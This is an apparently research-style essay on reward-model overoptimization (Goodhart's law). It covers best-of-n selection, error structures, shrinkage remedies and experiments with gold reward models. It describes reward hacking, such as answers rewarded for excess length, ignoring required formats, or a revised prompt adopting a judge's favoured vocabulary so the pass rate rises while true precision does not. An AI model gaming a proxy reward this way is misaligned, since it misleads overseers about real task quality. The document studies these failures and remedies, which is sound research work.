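Error variance that grows with distance does not always cause a downturn. Suppose the error for unusual answers still has a standard deviation of 5, but their true reward now has a standard deviation of 10. Both standard deviations are then ten times as large as for ordinary answers. The reliability is 100/125 = 0.8, the same as for ordinary answers, so g(u) = 0.8u at every score. Answers that score 6 have a mean true reward of 4.8 instead of 0.23.

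The same holds for any number of groups, as long as the true reward and the error grow by the same factor from one group to the next. The result is one of the elliptical distributions discussed earlier. It might describe unusual answers that are either brilliant or terrible, where a high score is still good evidence of brilliance. The outcome depends on whether the error variance grows faster than the variance of the true reward.

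Yu and colleagues provide a second case in their theoretical appendix, although they use it to argue for a remedy. They represent each answer to a fixed prompt as a vector drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The true reward is a linear function of the vector that depends only on some directions, the familiar ones. The learned reward is also linear and agrees with the true reward along the familiar directions, but it also gives weight to unfamiliar directions, so moving an answer twice as far along one of them doubles the resulting error.

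Yet the proxy and true rewards are both linear functions of one Gaussian vector, so they are jointly Gaussian. Yu and colleagues prove that best-of-n obtains a fraction

1/√(1 + σ_X²/σ_V²)

of the true reward that a perfect proxy would obtain. This fraction is the correlation ρ, as in the earlier Gaussian proof, so the only failure in this model is a shortfall.

The fitted line for length behaves in the same way. Once the line is fitted, its error is a fixed linear function of length. If length and the other features that determine the true reward are jointly Gaussian, and the true reward is linear in them, this error cannot cause a downturn. Very long answers have large errors, but they are rare enough that the errors as a whole are still Gaussian. In the example with two variances, large errors are far more common than they would be under a Gaussian with the same overall variance.

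The formula for the fraction also requires the familiar and unfamiliar parts of an answer to be uncorrelated, which is an unstated assumption in the proof. If they are correlated, the two rewards are still jointly Gaussian and the regression curve is still a straight line, but its slope could be negative.

### A penalty for distance

Yu and colleagues propose subtracting from each score a penalty proportional to the answer's estimated distance from the familiar directions. They prove in an appendix that with a large enough penalty, the selected answer's expected shortfall from the best of the n answers stays below a constant, however large n is. With plain best-of-n, this shortfall is (1 − ρ)σ_V · m_n, which keeps growing with n.

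The proof has three steps, which are simplest if the estimated distance is exact:

1. The penalty is at least as large as any error possible at that distance, so the penalized score never exceeds the true reward.
2. The selected answer has the highest penalized score, so its true reward is at least the penalized score of the truly best answer.
3. The best answer owes its quality to the familiar directions alone, so its distance along the unfamiliar ones is only average. On average, the penalty therefore costs it a fixed amount.

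In the worked example from the Gaussian proof, the true reward has standard deviation 1 and the error has standard deviation 4/3. With a single unfamiliar direction and the smallest sufficient penalty, the bound on the shortfall is 1.06. The shortfall of plain best-of-n exceeds 1.06 at about 150 samples and is 1.30 at 1,000, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only for large n.

Two details of the appendix need correction. The bound contains a factor of √(2/π), about 0.80, which is correct only when there is a single unfamiliar direction. Without the factor, the bound holds in general. The second error is in the number of network outputs needed to estimate the distance. Yu and colleagues train one network to imitate another on familiar answers and use the remaining difference between their outputs as the distance. In the linear version, this works because training on familiar answers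 cannot change the weights on unfamiliar directions. The appendix specifies many more outputs than familiar directions, but there must be more outputs than unfamiliar directions. With fewer, the two networks agree exactly on some unfamiliar answers, so those answers are not penalized.

Neither correction affects the main idea, that a penalty can keep the shortfall bounded. But in this model the true reward never falls even without a penalty, so the theorem does not show that the penalty prevents overoptimization. The evidence for that claim has to come from the paper's experiments with real reward models.

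### Ranking by posterior mean

In the example with two variances, the developer can do better by treating each score as evidence about the true reward. The posterior mean is the expected true reward of an answer given everything known about it. For an answer from a group with mean true reward μ, mean error zero and reliability r, it is

μ + r(U − μ).

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each score toward the group's mean, and pulls unreliable scores further. An unusual answer that scores 10 has a posterior mean of 0.38, so it ranks below an ordinary answer that scores 0.5 and has a posterior mean of 0.40.

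If the developer ranks answers by posterior mean, best-of-100 gains 2.24 instead of 1.74, best-of-1,000 gains 2.90 instead of 0.57, and best-of-10,000 gains 3.44 instead of 0.49. The downturn disappears because a correct posterior mean is a calibrated proxy. Ranking by it also gives the highest expected true reward of any rule that uses the same information.

Decision analysts have long studied this remedy. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider an analyst who estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option's true value will on average be lower than its estimate. With three options of equal value and an estimation error of standard deviation 1, the average shortfall is 0.85.

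Differences between the options' true values reduce the disappointment, though by less than the paper first reported. According to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), the disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, when the true values are one standard deviation apart. At that spacing, the analyst chooses the best option 73% of the time. When the values are three standard deviations apart, the disappointment is 0.07 and the analyst chooses the best option 98% of the time.

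The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the chosen option to fall short of its estimated value. If all the estimates have the same reliability and the same prior mean, shrinkage lowers the analyst's expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged. If reliability differs, shrinkage can change the choice. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. Nine others have labels that are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of these labels is 60. All nine contain 45 coins, so the box labeled 50 is the best choice.

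### What shrinkage requires

Smith and Winkler stress that a proper adjustment depends on the uncertainty in the true values as well as in the estimates. In the box example, the label error has a standard deviation of about 8.2. If the error is treated as Gaussian and the chooser expects boxes to contain 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5, the box labeled 60 has a posterior mean of 49.1, so the box with the exact label of 50 is better. If the chooser instead assumed a standard deviation of 10 for the boxes' contents, the posterior mean would be 54.0 and the chooser would wrongly take the box labeled 60.

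A hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates this spread from the whole set of estimates. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler use this approach. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2025) adjusts each estimate using its own standard error and a local shrinkage factor. In simulations, the method performed well even when its assumptions about sampling and selection were wrong.

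A reward model's scores do not come with standard errors, and the developer cannot estimate them from the spread of the scores alone. In the running example, the unusual scores have variance 26, of which 1 comes from the true reward and 25 from the error. If the two variances were swapped, the scores would have the same distribution, but their reliability would be 25/26 instead of 1/26. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs unusual answers with known true rewards. A random sample of 300 answers would contain only about three unusual ones, so the developer should search for them deliberately.

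Misjudging the error variance can greatly reduce the gain. Suppose the developer identifies every unusual answer correctly but believes that their errors have a standard deviation of 1 instead of 5. The developer then halves their scores, which is far too weak a correction, and best-of-1,000 gains only about 1.1, compared with 2.90 under the correct shrinkage.

A developer who can't identify unusual answers at all can still rank answers by the regression curve g(u), the posterior mean given the score alone. This ranking places a score of 3.3 above all others and a score of 2 above a score of 6. With the correct curve, best-of-1,000 gains about 2.3. But estimating the curve requires true rewards for high-scoring answers, which are rare in an ordinary sample.

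### Leaving the familiar region

satchlj, in *satchlj's shortform*, a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Goodhart's law is less serious than people think. The argument concerns regret, the difference in true reward between the best available option and the chosen one. If the error is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and independent of the true reward, expected regret among n options is at most about σ√(2 log n). The chosen option scores at least as high as the best one, so the regret cannot exceed the difference between their errors. The best option's error averages zero, and the chosen option's error is at most the largest of n errors. Even if the number of options grows exponentially, regret therefore grows only slowly.

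This bound is correct, but it does not rule out a downturn. The error in the two-variance example satisfies the same bound with σ = 5, which allows a regret of 18.6 at n = 1,000. The actual regret is 2.7, even though the true reward has already fallen more than a point from its peak.

One reader objected that Gaussian error describes only a very narrow range of situations, which an acting agent soon leaves. The reader's example was a body trying to stay upright. A slightly wrong joint movement puts the body in a worse position, from which the next movement is harder to get right, and within a second it may be on the ground with a broken hip. Errors measured during thousands of uneventful seconds of standing are almost useless for predicting such a fall. Another reply quoted the slogan that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. If the error were at most ε in size for every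 option, the true value of the highest-scoring option would be within 2ε of the best, so a large loss requires a large error somewhere. satchlj later added a note to the original post that began "It's bad".

The objection is strongest for agents that take many steps. In best-of-n, every candidate comes from the original model, so about 1% of the candidates are unusual however large n is. An agent that has a 1% chance of leaving the familiar region at each step, and never returns, has a 63% chance of being outside it after 100 steps. Shrinkage could still help in principle, but the developer would have to know how reliable the scores are in situations the training data hardly cover.

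## Constructed examples: error that depends on the true reward

In some of the examples so far, bad answers had larger errors because they were more often unusual or affected by a glitch. The error can also depend on the true reward more directly. The form of this dependence determines how it affects selection, and the simplest form, a linear one, never causes overoptimization.

### Linear dependence

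If the error X and the true reward V are jointly Gaussian with covariance c, the Gaussian proof applies. The true reward keeps rising if σ_V² + c is positive and falls from the start if it is negative, so no value of c gives a rise followed by a fall.

Majka and El-Mhamdi obtained their Gaussian result by extending *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, which had assumed independence. They find that a negative covariance can help, but this holds only at a fixed cut-off. Suppose the true reward V has standard deviation 1 and the error X has standard deviation 0.5. If the two are independent, answers that score 2 points above the mean have a true reward 1.6 above the mean on average. If their covariance c is −0.25, that average rises to 2.0. But the negative covariance also narrows the spread of the scores, so a score that high is rarer. Best-of-100 therefore raises the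 true reward by 2.24 with independent error and by only 2.17 with the negative covariance.

A downturn therefore needs some other kind of dependence. For example, the true reward could vary nonlinearly with the score, or the spread of the error could change with the true reward.

### A reward model that likes length

Suppose the reward model scores an answer by its length alone. Let L be the length in standard deviations from the average, with a standard normal distribution, and let

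U = L and V = L − L²/4.

Extra length helps up to L = 2, where the true reward is 1, and hurts beyond that. The error is L²/4, so the reward model overrates every answer that is not of average length, and very long answers most of all. This example has no noise, because answers with the same score always have the same true reward.

The correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.94. About seven of 300 ordinary answers would be longer than L = 2, the point where the true reward starts to fall.

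A tilt of b shifts the average length to b and leaves its variance at 1. The mean true reward is then b − (b² + 1)/4, compared with −1/4 without selection, so the gain is b − b²/4. The KL divergence is b²/2. Writing d for its square root gives b = √2·d and

true gain = √2·d − d²/2.

The gain peaks at 1.00 when the KL divergence is 2 nats, returns to zero at 8 nats, and is negative above that. The gain has the same form as d(α − βd), the curve that Gao and colleagues fit to their best-of-n experiments.

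Best-of-n gives a similar curve:

| n | Average length of the winner | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.11 |
| 35 | 2.11 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.37 |

Best-of-n peaks higher than tilting because its winners vary less in length. At the same average length, tilting produces more answers that are much too short or much too long. The decline after the peak is also slow. Best-of-n needs almost 50,000 samples to lose the whole gain, so an experiment that stopped at 100 samples would show something close to a plateau.

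For threshold selection, the gain is λ(t)(1 − t/4), where λ(t) is the mean length of the answers above the cut-off t. The gain peaks at 1.21 when the developer keeps the longest 5% of answers and falls to zero at t = 4.

Other optimization methods can exploit the same flaw. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that training can make a model more verbose, selection can keep the verbose candidates, and a revised prompt can ask for more detail. It also reports a case in which a revised prompt adopted the vocabulary that an automated judge favored. The judge's pass rate for the stated reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the true reward, the system's precision at identifying defects, did not change.

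### Unbiased error that is larger for bad answers

The reward model in the length example is biased because it systematically overrates long answers, but a downturn can occur even without bias. Let the true reward V be standard normal, and let the error be Gaussian with mean zero at every value of V. The error's standard deviation is 3 when V is negative and 0.5 otherwise, so the reward model scores good answers much more precisely than bad ones.

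| Score u | Share with negative true reward | Mean true reward g(u) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 3 | 76% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 97% | −0.51 |
| 5 | over 99% | −0.59 |

Good answers have small errors, so one can score 4 only if its true reward is exceptionally high, while a bad answer needs an error of only about 1.5 standard deviations. The reward model underrates bad answers as often as it overrates them, but selection discards the underrated ones.

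The regression curve peaks at 0.76 near a score of 1.8 and is lowest near 5. It then rises slowly towards zero but is still −0.49 at a score of 10. Threshold selection peaks at 0.46 when the developer keeps the top 37% of answers, and keeping only the top 10% is slightly worse than picking at random. Best-of-n peaks at about 0.35 with three or four samples, then falls to 0.14 with ten and −0.55 with 100. Error independent of the true reward could never push the average below its starting point.

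A partial improvement to a reward model can therefore do harm. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 3 for all answers, and the developer reduces it to 0.5 for the good ones only. The gain from best-of-2 rises from 0.18 to 0.27, but best-of-100 goes from a gain of 0.79 to a loss of 0.55. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.5 for the bad answers only is safe, and answers that score 4 then have a mean true reward of 0.92.

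It is unclear which pattern is more realistic. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* predicts that complicated plans will vary more in quality and be harder to evaluate. It adds that some excellent plans may be easier to evaluate, such as formal proofs, which a computer can check efficiently. If a checker reliably recognizes good proofs but a bad argument can sometimes fool it, the second pattern resembles the harmful case.

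The direction of the errors on bad answers matters more than their average. Suppose the reward model always underrates bad answers, by the absolute value of the same Gaussian error. Its bias is now 2.4 points on average, but no bad answer gets a positive score, and answers that score 4 have a mean true reward of 3.2. A test for bias would reject this reward model, although it is harmless, and accept the earlier harmful one.

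*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a similar point about training with policy gradients, a standard family of reinforcement learning methods. Training generally does not make an output more likely if its proxy reward is below the model's initial average proxy reward. A wrong score in that range is therefore usually harmless, unless the output is one of the best possible. The argument assumes that the model represents the output differently from high-scoring outputs, since otherwise making those more likely could also make this output more likely.

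### Unbiased error and unlimited loss

The loss in the last example was limited, but unbiased error can make it arbitrarily large. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* sets this as an exercise and solves it with errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative and that grow quickly as the true reward gets worse.

In a simple version, the true reward v is standard normal and the proxy has no error when v is zero or more. When v is negative, the error is |v|³ or −|v|³ with equal probability, so an answer with v = −3 gets a proxy score of 24 or −30. Among answers whose proxy score exceeds a cut-off, the mean true reward is 0.78 for a cut-off of 1, −0.16 for 2, −2.65 for 10 and −4.9 for 100.

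This happens because the worst answers have the largest errors. To score above 100, a good answer would need a true reward above 100, which practically never occurs. A bad answer needs a true reward below about −4.7 and a positive error. If the cut-off rises further, only still worse answers have errors large enough to exceed it.

The essay leaves a harder case as an exercise, in which the variance of the error is bounded. Making the large errors rarer solves it. When v is below −1, the error is |v|³ or −|v|³ with probability 1/(2v⁶) each, and zero otherwise. Answers with v above −1 have no error. The variance is never more than 1, but the mean true reward still falls without limit as the cut-off rises, because extremely good answers are rarer than moderately bad answers with a large positive error. A large loss is therefore possible even when the error has a mean of zero and a small variance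 at every level of true reward.

### Why dependence makes tilting unsafe

When the error is independent of the true reward, exponential tilting is safe because the factor for the error cancels. With dependence it no longer does. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the general formula for a reward that mixes true quality with a spurious feature. In the notation used here, it is

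E_b[V] = E[V exp(bV) m(V)] / E[exp(bV) m(V)], where m(v) = E[exp(bX) | V = v].

Tilting therefore multiplies the weight on each level of true reward by exp(bv), which favors good answers, and by m(v), which favors answers whose errors can raise their scores the most.

If the error at true reward v is Gaussian with mean μ(v) and variance σ²(v), then

log m(v) = bμ(v) + b²σ²(v)/2.

The effect of bias and the benefit from exp(bv) both grow in proportion to b, while the effect of the error variance grows with b². If bad answers have the larger error variance, this matters little under a weak tilt but can reverse the benefit under a strong enough one.

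The earlier example with right and wrong answers makes this easy to calculate. Half of all answers are right, and the scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for wrong ones. Tilting changes the log odds that an answer is right by

b − 0.625b².

The share of right answers rises from 50% to 60% at b = 0.8, returns to 50% at b = 1.6, and falls to 7% at b = 3. In the example with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, the mean true reward peaks at only 0.14, near b = 0.3, and drops to −0.41 at b = 1.

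Gans concludes that developers should use a stronger KL penalty, which means a smaller b, when they cannot avoid training on an imperfect reward. This is sensible, but the right penalty depends on how the error varies with the true reward. If right answers had the more variable scores, increasing b would keep raising their share. Gans also constructs a case with two kinds of answer in which the reward looks predictive in the training data, yet optimizing it lowers the share of acceptable answers.

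### A counterexample from an online discussion

In the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a commenter asked whether light-tailed errors are still safe when they depend on the true reward. Specifically, the commenter asked whether the true reward must grow without limit if the error averages zero and is light-tailed at every level of true reward.

The reply was no, with a counterexample. Let the true reward V be standard normal. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 4, and outside that range there is no error. The person who proposed it thought the mean true reward would tend to zero as the cut-off rises.

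A direct calculation gives a different limit. A very high score almost always comes from an answer in the noisy range, because an error with standard deviation 2 is much more likely to reach that score than a standard normal true reward is. Within the noisy range, the weight on true reward v at score u is proportional to

exp(uv/4 − 5v²/8).

As u grows, this weight concentrates at the upper end of the range, v = 1, so the mean true reward tends to 1, not to zero. The table compares the regression curve with the line 0.2u, which is the regression curve for independent error of the same variance.

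| Score u | Counterexample | Independent error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.00 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 10.00 |

The curve rises to 0.91, falls to 0.29 near a score of 4, and then climbs slowly towards 1. Strong selection is still better than a random pick, so the overoptimization in this example is milder than its proposer believed.

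The wrong limit does not affect the answer to the original question, since the true reward stays bounded. The proposer is also still right that reducing the error on very good answers can make strong selection worse. With independent error, an excellent answer sometimes receives a large positive error too and outscores a mediocre answer with the same error, but in the counterexample only mediocre answers can receive large positive errors.

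The limit depends on where the noisy range lies. If it ran from −2 to −1, the same reasoning would give a limit of −1, which is worse than no selection. If the standard deviation of the error were below 1, excellent answers at very high scores would outnumber mediocre ones with large positive errors, and the true reward would eventually grow with the score.

### Dependence and heavy tails

Majka and El-Mhamdi also analyze a heavy-tailed case without independence. The true reward is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The error is always positive, and at true reward v its density is proportional to

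x^(b−2) · exp(−v(x/η)^(b−1)).

Here b is not the tilt but a parameter that controls the tail, and η sets the scale of the error. The chance that the error exceeds x is exp(−v(x/η)^(b−1)), so large errors are concentrated among answers with very low true reward. For b of at least 2, the error is light-tailed at every single level of true reward. Over all answers together, however, it has a heavy tail:

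P(X > x) = 1 / (1 + (x/η)^(b−1)).

The mean true reward provably falls to zero, the worst possible value here, as the cut-off rises. If the error had the same heavy tail but were independent of the true reward, the mean would return to its starting value of 1.

The mean true reward may not start to fall until the cut-off is high. With b = 3 and η = 0.1, it rises from 1 to about 6.5 at a cut-off of 7, which about one answer in 900 exceeds. It is back near 1 at a cut-off of 12 and falls to 0.11 at a cut-off of 15, which one answer in 22,000 exceeds. A developer who tested only up to best-of-100 would find that the proxy works extremely well.

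Majka and El-Mhamdi describe the problem as worse when the error has a lighter tail, the reverse of what happens with independent error. This comes from comparing tails at the same cut-off. Among answers with an error above x, the mean true reward is

E[V | X > x] = 1 / (1 + (x/η)^(b−1)),

which is exactly the share of answers with an error that large. As the cut-off rises without limit, nearly the whole score comes to be error, so the ratio of the mean true reward to the share of answers kept tends to one, whatever the value of b. In that limit, a lighter tail makes the fall steeper in the cut-off but not in the share of answers kept, and this share is a better measure of selection strength. With a lighter tail, selection also has to be stricter before the limit is a good approximation. The result also covers only one family of distributions, so it is better evidence that dependence can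 be destructive than that it usually is.

### Is the split into true reward and error artificial?

All of these examples describe the proxy as the true reward plus an error. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* acknowledges that this may be unnatural. The error is the difference between the two rewards, and it may not correspond to any separate process in the world.

A proxy U can be written as U = V + X even when it is independent of the true reward V. The error X must then contain −V to cancel the true reward, so if U and V both have standard deviation 1, the correlation between X and V is −0.71. Describing this proxy as a measurement of V with added noise would be misleading.

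Whether the error is independent of V also depends on the units of the score. Suppose U = V + X, with X independent of V. If the reward model doubled every score, the error would be V + 2X, which is correlated with V, although best-of-n would choose the same answers. Thomas and Kwa handle this case by rescaling the proxy. But rescaling would not make the error independent if the reward model output exp(U).

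One reader of the essay thought this undermined its practical advice, which was to make sure that the errors are light-tailed, or else to have a reason to expect that training differs from selection or that dependence will help. The reader considered independence so unlikely that only the second part remained, which made the advice almost empty. The authors agreed that independence is a strong assumption but expected similar results under weaker ones. The reader replied that any weaker assumption would need its own argument that realistic cases satisfy it. The counterexamples above support the reader, because two natural weaker assumptions, that the error averages zero and that it has light tails at every level of true reward, are not enough even together.

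Some features of a research proposal raise its rating by making it better, while others, such as sophisticated vocabulary or an optimistic tone, raise it without improving it. The split is defensible if the two kinds of feature add up and vary separately, because the error is then a real quantity and roughly independent of quality.

Predicting whether the true reward will fall does not require settling this dispute. For rules that select on the proxy alone, the answer depends on the regression curve g(u), which can be defined for any pair of rewards without an error term. Khalaf and colleagues take this approach and describe their four possible curves using only the proxy and the true reward.

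The split matters more when a developer wants to repair the reward model, because different errors can produce the same g. In the length example, g(u) = u − u²/4. A reward model that ignored length but scored bad answers erratically could have nearly the same curve over the scores that occur in practice. Subtracting a penalty for excess length would remove the downturn in the first case and have no effect in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to check whether the high-scoring answers are all too long.

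## Experiments and measurements on learned reward models

In several experiments with learned reward models, best-of-n first raised and then lowered the true reward as n increased, which cannot happen if the proxy and true rewards are jointly Gaussian. The experiments provide much less evidence about the cause, because a mis-scored group of answers, large errors on unusual answers and errors that depend on quality can all produce nearly the same curve. Distinguishing these causes requires the true rewards of the highest-scoring answers, but most studies report only averages.

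### A gold reward model in place of human judges

Collecting enough human judgments to measure a fall in true reward would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, to provide the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could measure the true reward at every strength of selection.

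Gao et al. (2022) chose the formula d(α − βd) for best-of-n, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, using data up to n = 1,000. The formula then predicted the gold reward well up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it.

The formula has a single peak, at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. Because the formula never rises again after its peak, a good fit up to 60,000 samples suggests that the true reward recovers little, if at all, in that range. In the earlier glitch example, where one answer in 1,000 gets 20 extra points, the true reward starts to recover after about 2,600 samples. That kind of glitch is therefore unlikely to explain these curves, but a rarer one might, as might one that scores the affected answers without regard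 to their quality.

Reinforcement learning followed a different formula, d(α − β log d). This result is weaker evidence against the Gaussian model because the Gaussian proof only covers rules that treat answers with the same score alike, and reinforcement learning doesn't have to do that. A language model could learn to write one kind of high-scoring answer and neglect better answers with the same score. The true reward could then fall even if the two rewards were jointly Gaussian among the original model's answers.

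Adding a KL penalty during training raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward. The penalty affected the gold reward much as stopping training early would, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The design is limited because it treats the gold model's mistakes as truth. Gao and colleagues point out that people's labels can also differ from what people actually want, and that their experiment does not capture this second source of overoptimization. They also note that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. If a proxy and the gold model overrate the same answers, the experiment understates the harm a person would see.

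### What β measures

In the Gaussian model, best-of-n raises the true reward by ρσ_V · m_n, where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Dividing this gain by ρσ_V · d gives m_n/d. If the formula of Gao and colleagues holds, this ratio should equal a constant minus a multiple of d.

| n | d | m_n/d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.33 |
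| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.35 |

The ratio rises slightly, so the Gaussian model implies a slightly negative β of about −0.025ρσ_V. A clearly positive β therefore departs from the Gaussian model, and averaging over prompts cannot produce such a β, as shown earlier.

However, β can be positive even when the true reward never falls. In the earlier example, an answer is right exactly when a Gaussian variable that has correlation 0.6 with the score is positive, and the share of right answers among the winners never falls as n grows. Yet fitting d(α − βd) to the gains for 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 samples gives a β of about 0.07 and wrongly predicts a decline after a peak between 2,000 and 3,000 samples. β is positive only because the gains level off as accuracy approaches its limit of 100%. Evidence of overoptimization requires an observed fall in the true reward, which Gao and colleagues did find.

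Their lemma cannot explain this fall, so they attribute each coefficient to one of Manheim and Garrabrant's effects. Proxy scores grow roughly in proportion to d, so the difference between the proxy's slope and α measures the regressional effect, the ordinary shortfall of the true reward relative to the proxy. This matches the Gaussian model, where the true reward's slope is s times the proxy's.

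They expect extremal failures, in which the reward model breaks down on answers unlike its training data, to be mostly responsible for β, but they did not test this. Their main evidence is that β shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger, which they interpret as growing robustness. But β might also shrink because a larger proxy has fewer glitches or makes smaller errors on bad answers. The formula can't show whether extremal failures are responsible either, since the length example reproduced it exactly under tilting without any random error.

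Retraining would be a more direct test. Suppose the developer optimizes for a while, collects new comparisons of the resulting answers, trains a new proxy on them and continues. If each of k rounds covers a distance d/k and the coefficients stay the same, the total gain from reinforcement learning is

k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Four rounds would add 1.39βd. New labels would thus reduce the part of the loss that comes from β, as expected if unfamiliar answers cause it, but not the part that comes from α. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but left the experiment for future work.

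### How preference data limits the peak

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped, but α and β did not follow a clean pattern. In a September 2026 paper, Aouad and colleagues ask how the largest achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M.

Their theoretical model has a large stock of possible answers with independent Gaussian true rewards of standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, made without knowing which prompt will come up. They prove that no policy within a KL divergence of K can gain more than

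σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K is the bound from the Gaussian proof. The part with M comes from counting the answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so its expected true reward is the average. The developer can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM Gaussian draws, and the expected maximum grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. If p is 1%, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit only from 2.3σ to 4.2σ.

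This bound limits the gain in true reward but does not imply that the true reward falls. Aouad and colleagues prove that a developer can come close to the limit with a proxy that equals the expected true reward given the comparisons. Such a proxy is calibrated, so selecting more strongly on it never lowers the true reward. Overoptimization requires a worse proxy, such as one that gives high scores to answers about which the data contain little evidence.

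The proxy and true rewards may not be jointly Gaussian even when the true rewards are Gaussian. Suppose the comparisons cover a tenth of the relevant answers so thoroughly that the proxy scores them almost exactly, while every other answer gets the average score. In a plot of true reward against proxy score, 10% of the answers lie near the diagonal and 90% lie on a vertical line at the average score, so the two rewards are not jointly Gaussian.

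That pair is harmless because the proxy is calibrated. A neural network, however, extrapolates to unfamiliar answers rather than giving them all the average score, and its errors may be large. We cannot infer how a proxy errs from the shape of the true reward's distribution. In the earlier example with two error variances, the true reward was exactly standard normal, and best-of-n still overoptimized.

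Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold gain over the tested values of n. Across ten proxies with 0.6 billion parameters, a straight line in √log M accounts for 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

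The experiments are good evidence that the peak grows very slowly with data. They are weaker evidence for the exact √log M formula, because a line in log M fits the smallest proxies almost as well, at 99.0%, and the difference is not statistically significant. The two are hard to tell apart because √log M is almost a straight line in log M over this range. For the larger proxies, trained on noiseless labels, √log M does fit significantly better. When the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxies slightly better, but the difference was again not significant.

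The growth of the peak could also occur with jointly Gaussian rewards. The highest gain would then always be at the largest n, 8,192, and would be about 3.8ρσ_V. More data would increase this gain by raising the correlation ρ. Only a peak at a smaller n, followed by a drop larger than sampling noise, would be evidence against the Gaussian model, and the fits to peak height do not use the peak's location or the drop after it.

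### Penalizing unusual answers

The most direct experiment on error that grows away from the training data comes from an April 2026 paper by Yu and colleagues, who tried to remove the downturn by penalizing unusual answers. In their main test, a language model with 3 billion parameters generated up to 512 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. An answer counted as good only if it was correct. Accuracy rose and then fell with all three reward models they tried.

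As in the researchers' theoretical model, the penalty is the error a second network makes after learning to imitate a first one on familiar answers. Here the second network imitates the reward model's internal representation of an answer, and the familiar answers are the language model's own answers to the training problems. They compared three ways of choosing an answer: by the reward model's score, by the score minus the penalty, and by the lowest penalty alone, which selects the most typical answer. They also used two harder tests, MATH-500 (advanced mathematics problems) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks), without retraining the second network. Each table cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

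| Test | Score alone | Score minus penalty | Most typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removes most of the decline. The paper describes a steady improvement with n, but its table still shows a decline of 1.5 points.

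The choice of representation affects accuracy. When the second network had to predict the output of a random network instead, accuracy at n = 512 was at most 74.9%, and peak accuracy never exceeded that of the score alone. A more accurate predictor did not help either. Yu and colleagues explain that a network that predicts too well also predicts unusual answers well, so it no longer distinguishes them from ordinary ones.

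These results show that unusual answers are involved in the downturn, as the growing-variance account predicts, but they do not show that the variance of the error causes it. If unusual answers were as good as others on average and merely harder to score, choosing the most typical answer would be no better than choosing at random. But on BigBench-Hard, the most typical answer was right up to 22.9% of the time, and a random answer at most 17.3% of the time. The 17.3% is the peak accuracy when selecting by score alone, and that peak is taken over values of n that include n = 1, which amounts to picking at random. Typical answers are therefore better on average, and the penalty helps partly because it is a second measure of quality.

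The penalty may also work by detecting answers that ignore the required format. The instructions asked for the final number in a fixed format, and Yu and colleagues found that high-scoring answers often didn't follow this. For one problem, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and it lacked the required final line. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. For another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first.

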